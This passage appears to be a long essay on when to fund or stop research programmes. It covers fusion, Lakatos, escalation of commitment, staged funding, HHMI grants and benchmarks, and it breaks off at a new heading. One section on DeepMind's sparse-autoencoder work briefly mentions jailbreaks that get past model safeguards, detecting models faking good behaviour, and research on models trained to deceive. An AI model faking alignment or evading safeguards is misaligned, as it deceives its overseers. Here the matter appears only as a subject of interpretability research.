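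In fusion, light atomic nuclei join and release energy. The easiest reaction uses two heavy forms of hydrogen, deuterium and tritium, at more than 100 million degrees. In 1955 the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha predicted at a United Nations conference that people would learn to control fusion within two decades. In 1980 the US Congress passed a law calling for a demonstration plant around the end of the century.

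Fusion's defenders reply that many of these forecasts depended on funding that the research never received. A 1976 American plan projected a demonstration reactor by 1990 under the largest of several budgets and no reactor at all under the smallest. Actual spending soon fell below even the smallest. This is a fair answer to critics who quote the 1990 date without its conditions, but it does not explain later delays at projects that received their funding.

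Researchers have a good measure of how close they are. A hot gas of charged particles, called a plasma, keeps itself hot if fusion heats it at least as fast as heat escapes. Let *n* be its density, *T* its temperature and *τ* the confinement time, which is how long the plasma would take to lose its heat. Only a fifth of the fusion energy, *E*, stays in the plasma, and the reaction rate depends on a factor *R* that rises with temperature. The condition is

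*n*²*RE*/4 ≥ 3*nT*/*τ*, so *nτ* ≥ 12*T*/(*RE*)

Between about 100 and 200 million degrees, *R* grows roughly as *T*². Multiplying both sides by *T* therefore leaves a nearly constant number on the right:

*nTτ* ≥ about 3 × 10²¹ keV·s/m³

This is the triple product. One keV, a unit of energy that physicists also use for temperature, corresponds to about 11.6 million degrees. A plasma at 15 keV with 10²⁰ particles per cubic metre, far thinner than air, would need to hold its heat for about two seconds. Laser fusion meets a similar condition with a much denser plasma that lasts less than a billionth of a second.

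The triple product in the best magnetic machines rose by a factor of roughly 10,000 between the late 1960s and the late 1990s. In 1997 the European machine JET produced 16 megawatts of fusion power from 24 megawatts of heating, a ratio of 0.67. Progress on this measure then nearly stopped for a quarter of a century, mainly because going further required a much larger machine.

That machine is ITER, which 35 countries are building together in France. It should produce 500 megawatts of fusion power from 50 megawatts of heating, but it will not generate electricity. When the partners signed their agreement in 2006, they expected the first plasma in 2016. The schedule announced in 2024 puts the start of research in 2034, though with a more complete machine than under the earlier plan, and full operation with deuterium and tritium in 2039. Repairs to faulty parts, including misaligned joints and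 cracked cooling pipes, caused part of the delay.

### Ignition and the private machines

The National Ignition Facility in California fires 192 lasers at a capsule of fuel the size of a peppercorn. Its scientists set themselves a deadline of 2012 to get more energy out of the fuel than the lasers delivered. They fell far short of that goal in 2012 and reached it ten years later.

| Date | Laser energy in | Fusion energy out | Ratio |
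|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | about 1.8 MJ | a few thousandths of 1 MJ | about 0.001 |
| August 2021 | 1.9 MJ | 1.4 MJ | 0.7 |
| December 2022 | 2.05 MJ | 3.15 MJ | 1.5 |
| February 2024 | 2.2 MJ | 5.2 MJ | 2.4 |
| April 2025 | 2.08 MJ | 8.6 MJ | 4.1 |

These ratios leave out the electricity that runs the lasers, which is about 300 megajoules per shot. A turbine that converted 40% of the 2025 output to electricity would return 3.4 megajoules, about a ninetieth of what the lasers used. Modern lasers could be much more efficient. If 10% of their electricity reached the target, the ratio would have to be 25 before a plant could power its own lasers (1/(0.1 × 0.4)). The plant would also have to fire several times a second, whereas this facility typically fires no more than a few times a day. The government built the facility mainly for nuclear weapons research, so it can be worth its cost to the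 government even if laser power stations never work.

Private companies are trying to build a fusion power station sooner by using smaller machines. Commonwealth Fusion Systems, an MIT spin-off, relies on stronger magnets. In a machine of a given shape and size, fusion output can rise with the fourth power of the magnetic field, so doubling the field could multiply output by 16. The company first aimed to finish its test machine, SPARC, by 2025. At the start of 2026 it was still installing the magnets and planned to switch the machine on in 2027. Helion, which compresses plasma in pulses, had hoped to demonstrate electricity from its Polaris machine in 2024. In February 2026 it reported deuterium–tritium fusion and a temperature of 150 million degrees, but no net electricity. It has a contract to begin supplying Microsoft with electricity in 2028. Both companies have slipped by only a few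 years so far, and their next deadlines are close enough to be a useful test of their progress.

### When it would have been reasonable to shrink fusion

In about 1965, most magnetic fusion machines were losing heat so fast that many physicists feared a general law would make hotter plasma escape even faster and a practical reactor impossible. Lev Artsimovich, who led the Soviet programme, replied that a ring-shaped device called a tokamak was already confining plasma several times better than that law allowed. Western researchers doubted his measurements, but in 1969 a British team took its own laser equipment to Moscow and confirmed them.

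Cutting fusion research in 1965 would therefore have been reasonable on the evidence most people accepted, but the field might have lost its most successful machine. Laser fusion was in a similar position in 2012, when its best result was about a thousandth of its goal. Defenders said they could find out why the capsules were failing to compress evenly, and over the next decade they largely did. Whether stopping either line of research would have been a mistake depends on whether a fusion plant ever sells electricity at a price people will pay.

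### Comparing the warning signs

| | Cyc | Fifth Generation | Fusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main measure of progress | Assertions entered | Speed at running logic programs | Triple product and energy ratio |
| Dated forecasts | Missed repeatedly | Narrow goals largely met, broad ones missed | Missed repeatedly |
| Faster-improving rival | Statistical language processing | Ordinary processors | Solar power |
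| Earliest reasonable date to shrink | 1995 | 1988 | About 1965 |

Missed dates alone are a weak sign that a programme will fail. Fusion has missed its dates for longer than Cyc did, but fusion researchers could show how much progress they had made and how much remained. The number of assertions in Cyc's knowledge base measured only effort, and the speed of the Fifth Generation's machines measured performance at a task that few customers had.

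A rival's strength can also mislead funders. DNA looked better than mRNA in the 1990s, and support vector machines looked better than neural networks in 2005, so a funder who always followed the leader would have dropped two good directions. It matters whether the rival is getting better at the final task. Statistical programs were improving and soon transcribed real speech, but DNA vaccines were not improving at their final task. Solar power is a partial rival to fusion, and its falling cost makes it harder for fusion to compete, but a fusion plant could run at night.

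Cyc showed the clearest warning signs because it had missed its target dates and had no public measure of what it could do. To provide one, Davis proposed an outside evaluation by four or five experts, each working for several months over a couple of years, with some help from consultants and Cyc's staff. The evaluation would have taken a few person-years, compared with about 2,000 for Cyc itself.

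## Judging a programme halfway and setting terms for stopping

Anyone deciding whether to renew a programme that has missed its dates, as fusion and Cyc both did, needs to judge whether it is still making progress. The philosopher Imre Lakatos proposed a way to do this around 1970. His friend Paul Feyerabend objected that without a time limit, Lakatos's test would never give anyone a reason to stop.

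### Progressive and degenerating programmes

Lakatos judged whole research programmes. In his account, when a prediction fails, members of a programme keep its "hard core" of assumptions and change something in a "protective belt" of extra assumptions around it. Every programme makes such repairs, so a repair is not a bad sign in itself. A programme is progressive if its repaired theories predict new facts and at least some of the predictions come true. It is degenerating if they predict nothing new, or if the new predictions keep failing and members explain the failures away.

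According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos*, a prediction counts as new only if rival programmes and conventional wisdom do not already supply it. One of Lakatos's main examples was Halley's use of Newton's mechanics to predict correctly when and where a comet would return. His example of degeneration was Marxism, which predicted that the first socialist revolution would take place in the most industrialised society. When it took place in Russia, Marxists found an explanation after the event. Lakatos later accepted that a known fact can also count if the programme was not designed to explain it. For example, Einstein was working on other problems when he developed the theory of gravity that explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had known about for nearly a century.

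A programme can therefore be progressive even if it has earned nothing and each of its theories has turned out wrong. mRNA research was progressive in this sense in 2005, fifteen years before it produced a vaccine.

### Feyerabend's objection and Lakatos's reply

Lakatos accepted that a degenerating programme can recover, and he set no limit on how long that might take. Feyerabend argued that if funders use Lakatos's test to cut off degenerating programmes, they will end some that would have recovered, and that if they don't, the test has no practical effect.

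Lakatos replied that he was offering appraisal, not advice. In *Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, he wrote that modern methodologies give rules for judging "ready, articulated theories", and that methodologists have given up hope of telling scientists how to solve problems. In his view, scientists may stay with a degenerating programme as long as they admit that it is doing badly. His position is consistent, but it doesn't settle whether a funder should keep supporting such a programme. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares his position to a police force that can call people criminals but never arrest them.

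Feyerabend was right about the danger of abandoning a programme because it appears to be degenerating. In 1974 Peter Urbach, working closely with Lakatos, argued that researchers who attributed differences in average IQ between groups to environment were in a degenerating programme. In 1987 James Flynn showed that people scored far higher than their parents or grandparents had, a difference that heredity could not explain. A funder who had dropped the environmental programme on Urbach's appraisal would have made a false negative error.

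A funder only has to judge whether the next instalment is worth paying, not whether the programme could ever recover. Many management researchers believe that people make this judgement badly once they have committed themselves.

### Escalation of commitment

Escalation of commitment means putting more into a failing course of action because of an earlier decision to pursue it. In a 1976 experiment, the psychologist Barry Staw asked business students to imagine that they were running a company's finances. Some students chose which of two divisions would get $10 million of extra research money, while others were told that somebody else had already chosen. Staw then gave the students both divisions' results for the next five years. Half the students were told that the chosen division had done badly, and the other half that it had done well. The students then divided another $20 million between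 the two divisions.

Students who had chosen a division that then did badly gave it 64.8% of the new money, or about $13 million, compared with 46.0% among students whose choice had gone well. The effect was weaker among students who had not made the first choice.

Later experiments give much less support for this result. *Escalation Bias* (Armstrong, Coviello and Safranek, 1993) replaced the research spending with advertising or product design and made seven comparisons with 365 students. On average, students reinvested 54% after bad results and 55% after good ones. Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers repeated Staw's own scenario in the Economics and Business Review (2021) with another 365 people, who gave more to the division that was doing better. A preregistered replication, *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), found partial support for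 Staw.

Armstrong and colleagues also point out that nobody in Staw's experiment had enough information to know which division would earn more from the new money. A student could reasonably think that research needs more than five years, or that the weaker division needed the money more. People treated winners and losers differently, but the experiment could not show that they were wrong to do so. Other research does find that people commit the sunk-cost fallacy by letting money they cannot recover influence their decisions, but continuing after bad results is weak evidence that somebody has committed it.

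### How fear of escalation can cause early exits

After one embarrassing failure, a manager may become too quick to stop the next project. Nickel, Schuhmacher and Kuester (2026), in *How decision failures shape escalation of commitment*, tested how past mistakes affect later decisions. They asked 126 managers to imagine having already backed a new airbag sensor, which had cost €15.68 million to develop. Launching it would cost another €3 million and would probably earn €250,000 a year, half the company's target.

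Before deciding whether to fund the airbag launch, each manager read about an earlier project. Half read that they had recommended launching a brake sensor that then failed. The others read that they had advised against launching it and that a competitor had succeeded with a similar product. On an 11-point scale, those told they had missed a success were about 1.2 points more willing to fund the launch. Both groups saw the same forecasts for the airbag, so the difference came from the unrelated earlier project.

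The effect was small to moderate. The launch of the airbag sensor would have taken 12 years to earn back its cost, so stopping was the sensible choice and the experiment does not show managers dropping good projects. Every manager in it had an earlier failure, so either mistake could have caused the gap. But most real managers will have more experience of the kind of failure that favours stopping, because false negatives usually go unnoticed.

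Warnings about escalation can add to this pressure. *The Persistence Dilemma in Long-Duration Creative Projects* (Fetzer, 2021) cites the management scholar Drummond, who argues that the focus on avoiding escalation distracts from cases where an organisation should press on. People also tend to call the same behaviour tenacity if the project succeeds and obstinacy if it fails, so a committee that accuses a team of escalation halfway through is assuming the project will fail before it can know that.

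### The value of paying in stages

Funding a project in stages can make it a good investment even if it is too risky to fund all at once. If a project costs 12 units and has a 10% chance of returning 100, its expected return is 10, so it loses 2 on average. Suppose instead that the first stage costs 2, the second costs 10, and 25% of such projects pass the first. The expected cost falls to 2 + 0.25 × 10 = 4.5. If the first stage rejects no good projects, the project gains 10 − 4.5 = 5.5 on average.

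If the first stage still passes 25% of all projects but rejects 30% of the good ones, the expected return falls to 7 and the expected value to 2.5. The expected value reaches zero if the first stage rejects 55% of the good projects. Choosing projects at random would reject 75% of the good ones and lose 2 units, the same as funding every project to the end. Avoiding the 30% loss is worth 3 units per project, so the funder could more than double its spending on the first stage to make it accurate.

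Roberts and Weitzman (1981), in *Funding Criteria for Research, Development, and Exploration Projects*, worked out the general rule for a project that pays only on completion and that a funder can stop at any time. Let *C* be the expected cost of finishing it, *μ* the expected payoff if somebody finishes it, and *σ* the standard deviation of that payoff. The funder should continue if

*C* ≤ *σφ*(*μ*/*σ*) / [1 − *Φ*(*μ*/*σ*)]

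Here *φ* is the height of the standard normal curve at a given point, and *Φ* is the area under the curve to the left of that point. The formula leaves out money already spent. The table applies the rule to a project that needs another 10 units to finish.

| Uncertainty about the payoff, *σ* | Lowest expected payoff that justifies continuing |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10 |
| 5 | 7.9 |
| 10 | 3.0 |
| 12.5 | about 0 |
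| 20 | −10.4 |

When there is more uncertainty, the funder can accept a lower expected payoff, because very good news is more likely and the funder can stop if the news is bad. The expected payoff can even be negative, for instance if a new technology will probably be worse than the one it would replace.

The rule depends on the team learning as it spends. Roberts and Weitzman assume that when half the cost remains, so does half the uncertainty. They chose this rate as a compromise because economists disagreed about whether uncertainty falls faster or slower. If the team learns nothing until the last step, as with the treasure chest in Deep Sea, the right to stop early is worthless and the expected payoff has to cover the whole remaining cost. A team that asks for more money because its project is uncertain should therefore name the next result that would reduce the uncertainty and say what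 it would cost.

### Writing the terms before the results

A dated milestone for a programme works best when it is a new prediction in Lakatos's sense, a result that its researchers expect to achieve and that rival programmes cannot already achieve. Learning from ordinary text was a better milestone for Cyc than reaching a million assertions, because hiring more staff could not guarantee it.

A stopping rule can supply the time limit that Lakatos left out. Suppose a programme costs 10 units a year and has a 40% chance of being good. A good programme has a 50% chance each year of producing a payoff of 100, and a bad one never produces one.

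| Years without a payoff | Chance that the programme is good | Expected return from one more year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 20 |
| 1 | 25% | 12.5 |
| 2 | 14% | 7.1 |

The funder should stop after two years without a payoff, because a third year would cost more than it is expected to return. If the payoff were 200, the limit would be three years. The two-year rule would also end a quarter of the good programmes, a false-negative rate the funder can see before starting. The figures are guesses, but a committee that writes them down can later argue about which guess was wrong. The committee should change the rule only because of new information, which does not include how much it has already spent.

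The same document also protects a team from being stopped too early. If everyone expected two poor years, one poor year is not a reason to stop. Formal procedures are less certain to cure escalation. FORRT's *Deescalation strategies*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one attempt to repeat a well-known study of techniques for reducing escalation, and that attempt failed.

When a programme misses its milestone because something it needs from outside, such as a technology, is not yet available, the funder can keep a small team instead of closing the programme. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the technology will arrive within ten years, and that rebuilding a closed group would then lose time worth 30 units. Preserving the team's skills is worth about 6 units. A team that costs half a unit a year is worth keeping, but one that costs two units a year is not. If even the small team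 is too expensive, the funder should close the programme, state what would justify reviving it, and have someone agree to watch for that condition.

### Google DeepMind and sparse autoencoders

Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside AI models, had to decide in 2025 whether to continue its work on sparse autoencoders, in which it had invested heavily. These are networks that re-express a model's internal activity as a combination of features, only a few of which are active at any time. Researchers try to work out which concept each feature represents by looking at the text that activates it.

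Many researchers hoped these features were the true concepts inside a model, but there was no list of true concepts to check them against. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues therefore chose a practical test. They reasoned that if sparse autoencoders were ever going to help with ambitious goals, such as detecting whether a model is faking good behaviour, the autoencoders should already make something new possible.

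The task was to detect when a user wanted help with something harmful, using the internal activity of Gemma 2, a model with 9 billion parameters. The team compared a classifier built on a few meaningful features with a baseline linear probe, a simple classifier that learns from labelled examples and uses all of the model's activity at one layer. It trained both on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other sources, some containing "jailbreaks" (tricks for getting past a model's safeguards) that were absent from the training set. The team expected the feature-based classifier to pick up fewer accidental patterns and so cope better with new jailbreaks.

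That new prediction failed. The linear probe was nearly perfect, even on the new jailbreaks. A classifier using one feature could not fit even the training examples, and one using about 20 features fitted them but did clearly worse than the linear probe on the new prompts. Training the autoencoders further on conversations closed only about half the gap. A linear probe also did worse when given the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activity instead of the original, which suggests that the autoencoder was discarding useful information.

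This result alone would not have made Smith and colleagues change course, but other groups had also found that sparse autoencoders performed worse than simpler methods, and most of the successes involved narrow or contrived tasks. The team decided to stop giving priority to basic research on them "for the moment" but kept them as a tool. The autoencoders had helped the team find accidental patterns in its own training data, such as differences in formatting between harmful and harmless prompts.

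Some of the supporting evidence came from a paper that shares two of its five authors with the DeepMind study. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found that simple baselines could match the apparent benefits of sparse autoencoders (SAEs). In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, the researchers wrote that they "really wanted SAEs to win" and were discouraged when promising results kept disappearing once they had found a strong baseline.

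There is a good case for continuing the more ambitious research. A linear probe needs labelled examples, so it can find only what somebody already knows to look for, whereas a sparse autoencoder needs no labels and might be most valuable for revealing a form of deception that nobody had thought of. The harmful-intent test could not measure that. Its baseline was also so good that sparse autoencoders had almost no room to beat it, although the team would have counted coming close as a success. Requiring immediate usefulness would also have counted against mRNA research in 1995. Smith and colleagues themselves say that it is extremely hard to tell fundamental flaws from fixable ones, and they welcomed a new variant, Matryoshka autoencoders, that seemed to reduce two known problems.

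Cutting back was still reasonable, because the team had given the method a fair chance on a task where it expected an advantage, tried to repair it, and found another method that worked better and took less compute. The decision was also limited, since the team moved to other interpretability research, such as studying models that researchers had deliberately trained to deceive, and did not tell everyone else to stop. The team would return to the work if it found an important and tractable direction or if others made significant progress on the core problems. Those conditions are too vague for anyone to tell when they have been met. A better condition would be that a classifier with 20 features matches the linear probe on the same 3,850 prompts.

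Evidence since then has mostly gone against the original hope. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested sparse autoencoders on artificial data for which they knew every true feature, and the autoencoders recovered only 9% of those features. The DeepMind team had no known features to check its results against. Artificial data may be a poor guide to the inside of a language model, but anyone who proposes a better autoencoder can now try it on this test before asking for the money to train one on a large model.

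## Funding that tolerates early failure

A rule for stopping research also affects which projects people attempt. A scientist who must show results within three years has a reason to choose a topic that will produce them in time, even if a riskier topic would be more valuable. Economists have worked out what kind of contract makes the riskier choice attractive, and have tested the idea in experiments with volunteers and by studying biologists' careers.

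### Manso's model of exploration

*Motivating Innovation* (Manso, 2011) models an employer who hires a worker for two periods, each ending in success or failure. The conventional method succeeds 50% of the time. A new method has a 30% chance at first, but if it succeeds once, its estimated chance rises to 70%. A worker who loafs succeeds 25% of the time. A worker who explores tries the new method in the first period, then keeps it in the second if it succeeded or returns to the conventional method if it failed.

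With these numbers, exploring loses an average of 0.2 successes in the first period. It gains an average of 0.06 in each later period, because there is a 30% chance of finding a method that is 20 percentage points better. Exploring is therefore worthwhile only if there are at least four later periods, or if at least four people can use the discovery in a single later period, so a funder with a short horizon would be right to reject it.

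Suppose the employer wants exploration but sees only the results, and either method requires one unit of effort from the worker per period. An ordinary contract pays 4 units per success, just enough to make the conventional method as attractive as loafing. A worker under this contract expects to earn 4 units with the conventional method and 3.44 by exploring, so nobody explores. Manso's formulas give the cheapest contract that makes exploring equally attractive.

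| Results in the two periods | Ordinary contract | Exploration contract |
|---|---|---|
| Success, success | 8 | 13.3 |
| Success, failure | 4 | 0 |
| Failure, success | 4 | 4.7 |
| Failure, failure | 0 | 0.7 |

The exploration contract pays nothing for an early success, because the conventional method is more likely to produce one. It pays a little for an early failure, which is 1.4 times as likely with the new method as with the conventional one. Two successes are slightly less likely with the new method, so an early failure is better evidence that the worker explored than two successes are. But workers who shirk fail even more often, so the employer has to combine this small payment with a large reward for lasting success. If the new method were less likely to fail at first, the best contract would pay nothing for failure but would still let the worker earn a reward in the second period.

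The employer also has to commit to both periods in advance. A worker could match the new method's 30% success rate with much less effort by loafing four times out of five and using the conventional method the fifth time. The employer can't tell this worker from one who tried the new method by looking at one period's results, so with these numbers no series of one-period contracts will produce exploration. A funder who makes a new decision each year has the same problem.

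The threat of dismissal discourages loafing, but it also makes the conventional method safer for the worker than trying a new one. When the second effect matters more, the employer does best by promising to keep some workers it would later prefer to dismiss. Workers also need prompt feedback, because they can't abandon a bad method if they don't know it failed.

People may doubt a promise to tolerate failure. Manso describes a team at Bank of America that tested new services in 25 branches. The team had a target failure rate of 30%, but only 10% of its experiments failed in the first year. Its leader explained, "If we have too many failures, we just won't be accepted."

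### The lemonade-stand experiment

In *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?*, Ederer and Manso (2013) tested the theory with 379 people who each ran a computerised lemonade stand for 20 periods. A letter from the previous manager described a good strategy for selling in the business district and said the manager had never tried anywhere else. The best location was the school, but it needed a different recipe and a lower price, so people who moved there usually lost money at first.

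Ederer and Manso varied only the pay.

| Pay | Share of people at the school in the last period |
|---|---|
| Fixed wage | 60% |
| Half of all profits | 40% |
| Half of profits from the last ten periods | 80% |
| The same, but the game ends after ten periods if early profits are too low | 45% |
| The same threat, with a payment if the game ends early | 65% |

People who shared in all the profits mostly adjusted the old recipe, and when they tried another location they gave up sooner. Cautious people did particularly badly under this contract. Those on a fixed wage could explore without risking their pay, but they were less systematic, and 55% kept careful records of what they had tried, compared with 82% of those paid for late profits.

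The threat of early termination removed most of the benefit of paying people for late profits. People could pass the ten-period test without leaving the business district, so the test rewarded staying there. A midterm review of a research grant may similarly reward routine work if a scientist can pass it with routine papers.

Exploring was the right choice in this game because Ederer and Manso had designed it to include a better location. The experiment shows that pay changes how people search, but a funder still has to judge whether a research direction is likely to contain anything worth finding.

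### Howard Hughes investigators and NIH grants

The best-known evidence from working scientists is *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011), which compares biologists supported by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private American charity, with similar biologists who relied on grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH).

| | HHMI | Standard NIH grant |
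|---|---|---|
| What it funds | A person, who can change direction | A project with stated aims |
| Usual length of a term | Five years | About three years |
| First renewal | Fairly lenient | As strict as any other |
| After a refusal | Two more years of reduced money | The grant ends |

The study compared 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 scientists who had won prestigious early-career prizes. Azoulay and colleagues gave more weight to the prize winners whose records most resembled those of the HHMI scientists before their appointment. They compared how each group's output changed over time, which removes the effect of any fixed difference in ability between the groups.

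HHMI scientists published 39% more papers than expected from the comparison, and 96% more papers in the top 1% by citations. They also moved into new topics more often, judging by their papers' keywords. They had 35% more flops, meaning papers that, after adjusting for age, were cited less than the scientist's least-cited work from before the appointment.

The results could also reflect HHMI's skill at picking people who are about to do great work. Matching can only use what is on record, whereas HHMI's reviewers could also judge a candidate's plans and unpublished results. Azoulay and colleagues reply that flops increased too, when a group of rising stars should have had fewer of them. This gives their case some support, but less than it first appears, because total output rose by 39% and flops by 35%, so the share of papers that flopped hardly changed. The share that reached the top 1%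 rose by about 40%.

HHMI also gave its scientists more money than a typical NIH grant. That could easily explain the extra papers, and a well-funded laboratory can afford a risky side project whatever its funding terms. The prestige of the appointment may also have attracted citations, which would have reduced the number of flops, and better students, who could have improved the work itself. The study therefore shows that the HHMI package as a whole worked well for elite biologists, but not how much of the benefit came from tolerance of failure. To find that out, a funder would have to give equal sums to similar scientists and choose by lottery who gets the longer term.

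### Bell Labs

Bell Labs, where the first practical solar cell was made, is the usual example of a company that gave researchers time. Its owner, AT&T, had a monopoly on most American telephone service, and regulators let it recover research costs through telephone charges. Bell Labs could therefore plan decades ahead without worrying that a rival would take AT&T's customers.

Bell Labs researchers also had many practical problems to work on. AT&T needed something smaller and more reliable than the vacuum tubes and mechanical switches in its network, and Bell Labs physicists invented the transistor in 1947. The company's first large electronic telephone exchange opened in 1965. Karl Jansky discovered radio waves coming from the Milky Way while investigating the causes of static on transatlantic radio calls. AT&T made its own equipment and ran the network, so it could manufacture and use the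 lab's useful inventions itself.

Few companies can copy this. A company with competitors may pay for a discovery that they then profit from, while AT&T could use almost any improvement in communications itself. The US government broke up AT&T's telephone monopoly in 1984, and the laboratory's later owners had much less freedom to wait for results. Telephone customers also paid for the monopoly. Copying only the long deadlines would leave out the steady income and the practical problems, and nobody can tell from one laboratory which of the three mattered most.

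Bell Labs also persisted with an idea that turned out to be the wrong one. From the 1930s to the 1970s, its engineers worked on hollow metal pipes to carry long-distance calls as very short radio waves. The pipes worked in a field trial in 1975, but optical fibre would soon do the job better and more cheaply.

### What tolerance costs

Longer terms keep weak projects going and leave less money for new ones. Suppose a funder can pay for 210 laboratory-years, and that 10% of directions are good but need seven years to succeed. The funder can give 30 laboratories seven years each, or fund more laboratories and review them after three years. In the table, the review stops 80% of the bad directions.

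| Terms | Laboratories started | Expected successes |
|---|---|---|
| Seven years, no review | 30 | 3.0 |
| Review passes 70% of good directions | 53 | 3.7 |
| Review passes 50% of good directions | 54 | 2.7 |
| Review passes 70%, but only 7% of directions are good | 53 | 2.6 |

The review is worth having if it passes more than about 56% of the good directions. In the last row, scientists respond to the review by proposing safer work, so only 7% of directions are good in the funder's sense. The review is as accurate as before, but the funder gets fewer successes than it would have without a review. Staged funding can therefore lose the advantage it had when project quality was fixed.

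Some funders have chosen longer terms. In 2024 HHMI promised 26 new investigators about $11 million each over seven years, and the Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, supports its core scientists for eight years at a time. These terms are too recent for a study that covers as many years as the one by Azoulay and colleagues. In 2025 the NIH began paying for more of its grants in full at the start instead of a year at a time. This makes the commitment firmer, but each grant paid this way takes more of that year's budget, so the agency can make fewer new awards.

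### Cancer trials that take too long

Companies may avoid slow research even when no manager is threatening to stop it. In *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?*, Budish, Roin and Williams (2013) examined cancer trials from 1973 to 2011. A company usually has to show that a cancer drug helps patients live longer, which takes more time if the patients would have lived for years anyway. A private company funded a three-year trial in advanced prostate cancer, while the government's National Cancer Institute funded an 18-year trial in early prostate cancer.

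The same pattern appears across the field. Nearly 12,000 trials were open to patients whose cancer had spread widely, about 10% of whom survive for five years. Just over 6,000 were open to patients with localised cancer, about 70% of whom survive that long. Fewer than 500 trials aimed to prevent cancer.

Patents help explain why companies avoid slow trials. An American patent lasts 20 years from filing, and companies usually file when they discover a drug, not when they start selling it. If a company files as its trial begins, a three-year trial leaves 17 years of protected sales and an 18-year trial leaves two. A 1984 law allows extensions of up to five years, which would still give the slower drug only seven. Impatient managers or investors may add to the problem, but Budish and colleagues could not separate their effect from that of patents.

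Scientists might also have had fewer good ideas for treating early cancer. Budish and colleagues tested this by looking at blood cancers, for which regulators often accept a surrogate endpoint (an earlier measurement, such as a blood-cell count, used in place of survival). Among these cancers, longer survival was not associated with fewer trials. Publicly funded trials also favoured patients with short survival times, but less strongly than private ones did. Williams said the finding "doesn't mean that the private firms are doing anything wrong", since they are responding to their incentives, Drug Discovery News reported.

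Budish and colleagues estimate that the delays cost Americans diagnosed with cancer in 2003 about 890,000 years of life. That figure is very rough because it assumes that other cancers would respond to faster measures as blood cancers did. The comparison still suggests that funders can reduce the need for patience by finding a trustworthy early measure. But the measure has to predict the real outcome. Doctors can track a protein called PSA in men with prostate cancer, but it was unclear whether a drug that lowered PSA would help them live longer. Accepting a bad early measure would bring in more research money and produce more false positives.

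### Benchmarks as a way of choosing what to fund

Machine learning has the opposite problem from cancer prevention, because researchers can score a new method within days on a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks. Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that the field relies on these scores so heavily that researchers have nowhere to keep pursuing unusual ideas. They accept that benchmarks made progress easy to compare and helped funders to recognise it, but they worry about what happens when publication, jobs and money all depend on the same kind of score.

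Some ideas become valuable for a purpose nobody originally had in mind. Lotfi and colleagues call this exaptation, a term from evolutionary biology. The transformer's attention mechanism came partly from research on machine translation, and biologists later used related networks to predict the shapes of proteins. A translation benchmark could not have measured that benefit. Until somebody finds the new use, such an idea has to survive for other reasons, as neural networks did with help from CIFAR.

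Lotfi and colleagues think the problem is worse for research on making AI safe or understandable. People still disagree about what it means for a system to be aligned with human values, whereas they can agree on whether a photograph contains a bird. If funders choose a metric too early, researchers may get very good at something that turns out not to matter.

The historical evidence for this argument is mixed. Lotfi and colleagues cite the 2014 paper that introduced generative adversarial networks, in which one network learns to make realistic images by trying to fool another. The paper did not claim better results than existing methods, and one reviewer thought it might not be strong enough. But the conference accepted it, so peer review worked in that case. Lotfi and colleagues also concede that nobody can observe the ideas that were lost, and that all their examples eventually succeeded.

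They reply that conservationists protect species without knowing which ones will prove essential. That is a good reason to fund some variety, but funders can't use it to decide how much. They also cite studies finding that AI research has concentrated on fewer themes. This could be a loss, or researchers may have sensibly moved to what works.

The changes that Lotfi and colleagues propose are modest enough to try without settling the question. A conference or funder could rank proposals separately for novelty and for benchmark results, then accept the best from each list. It could choose by lottery among proposals of nearly equal quality, and treat strong disagreement between reviewers as a possible sign of an unusual idea. Lotfi and colleagues also want longer-term funding. A funder could reserve a fixed share of its budget for such work, which limits the loss if most of the work fails,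 and judge that share by its few best results after seven or ten years.

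## Whether searching many directions in parallel favours quick wins

A laboratory with enough workers can try every idea briefly instead of choosing between safe and unusual ones. Such parallel exploration favours quick wins. It can still find more directions that are slow to produce results than a random choice would, provided that they pass the brief trial more often than the average direction does.

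### A thousand directions and one probe

Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 candidate directions. Thirty are good and produce results quickly, 30 are good but take longer, and 940 are bad. Its probe passes 80% of the quick ones, 10% of the slow ones and 5% of the bad ones.

| | Quick | Slow-paying | Bad | Slow-paying share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the probe | 30 | 30 | 940 | 3.0% |
| Passed | 24 | 3 | 47 | 4.1% |
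| Failed | 6 | 27 | 893 | 2.9% |

The laboratory began with equal numbers of quick and slow-paying good directions, and now has eight quick ones for every slow-paying one. It should give every direction that passed a full test, meaning enough time and money to show whether the direction is good, before it tests randomly chosen failures to recover some of the 27 slow-paying ones it lost. Both kinds of good direction are more common among those that passed, so a full test is worth more there, however valuable a slow success may be. Fully testing all 74 that passed would find three slow-paying good directions, while 74 full tests without a probe would find about two.

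Now suppose that the probe passes slow-paying directions no more often than bad ones, at 5%.

| | Quick | Slow-paying | Bad | Slow-paying share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passed | 24 | 1.5 | 47 | 2.1% |
| Failed | 6 | 28.5 | 893 | 3.1% |

If a quick success is worth one unit and a slow one *V* units, a full test is worth (24 + 1.5*V*)/72.5 on a direction that passed and (6 + 28.5*V*)/927.5 on one that failed. The two are equal when *V* is about 32, and above that a full test is worth more on a direction that failed. If the slow success also arrives 30 years later, an interest rate of 5% raises the threshold to about 140.

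If slow-paying directions pass the probe less often than the average for all directions, which is about 7% here, they make up a larger share of the failures and a smaller share of the survivors than they did of the original pool. Quick winners raise that average, so this can happen even when the probe passes slow-paying directions slightly more often than bad ones.

These figures also show how good a researcher's taste has to be to match the probe. With the original probe, and a slow success worth ten quick ones, a full test is worth 0.73 units on a survivor and 0.30 on a random failure. A researcher would therefore do about as well as the probe by picking failures two and a half times as likely to be good as a random one. To do that, they would have to notice something the probe misses, and people who learned their taste from quick experiments will probably prefer the same directions that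 pass the probe.

### Races for the first result

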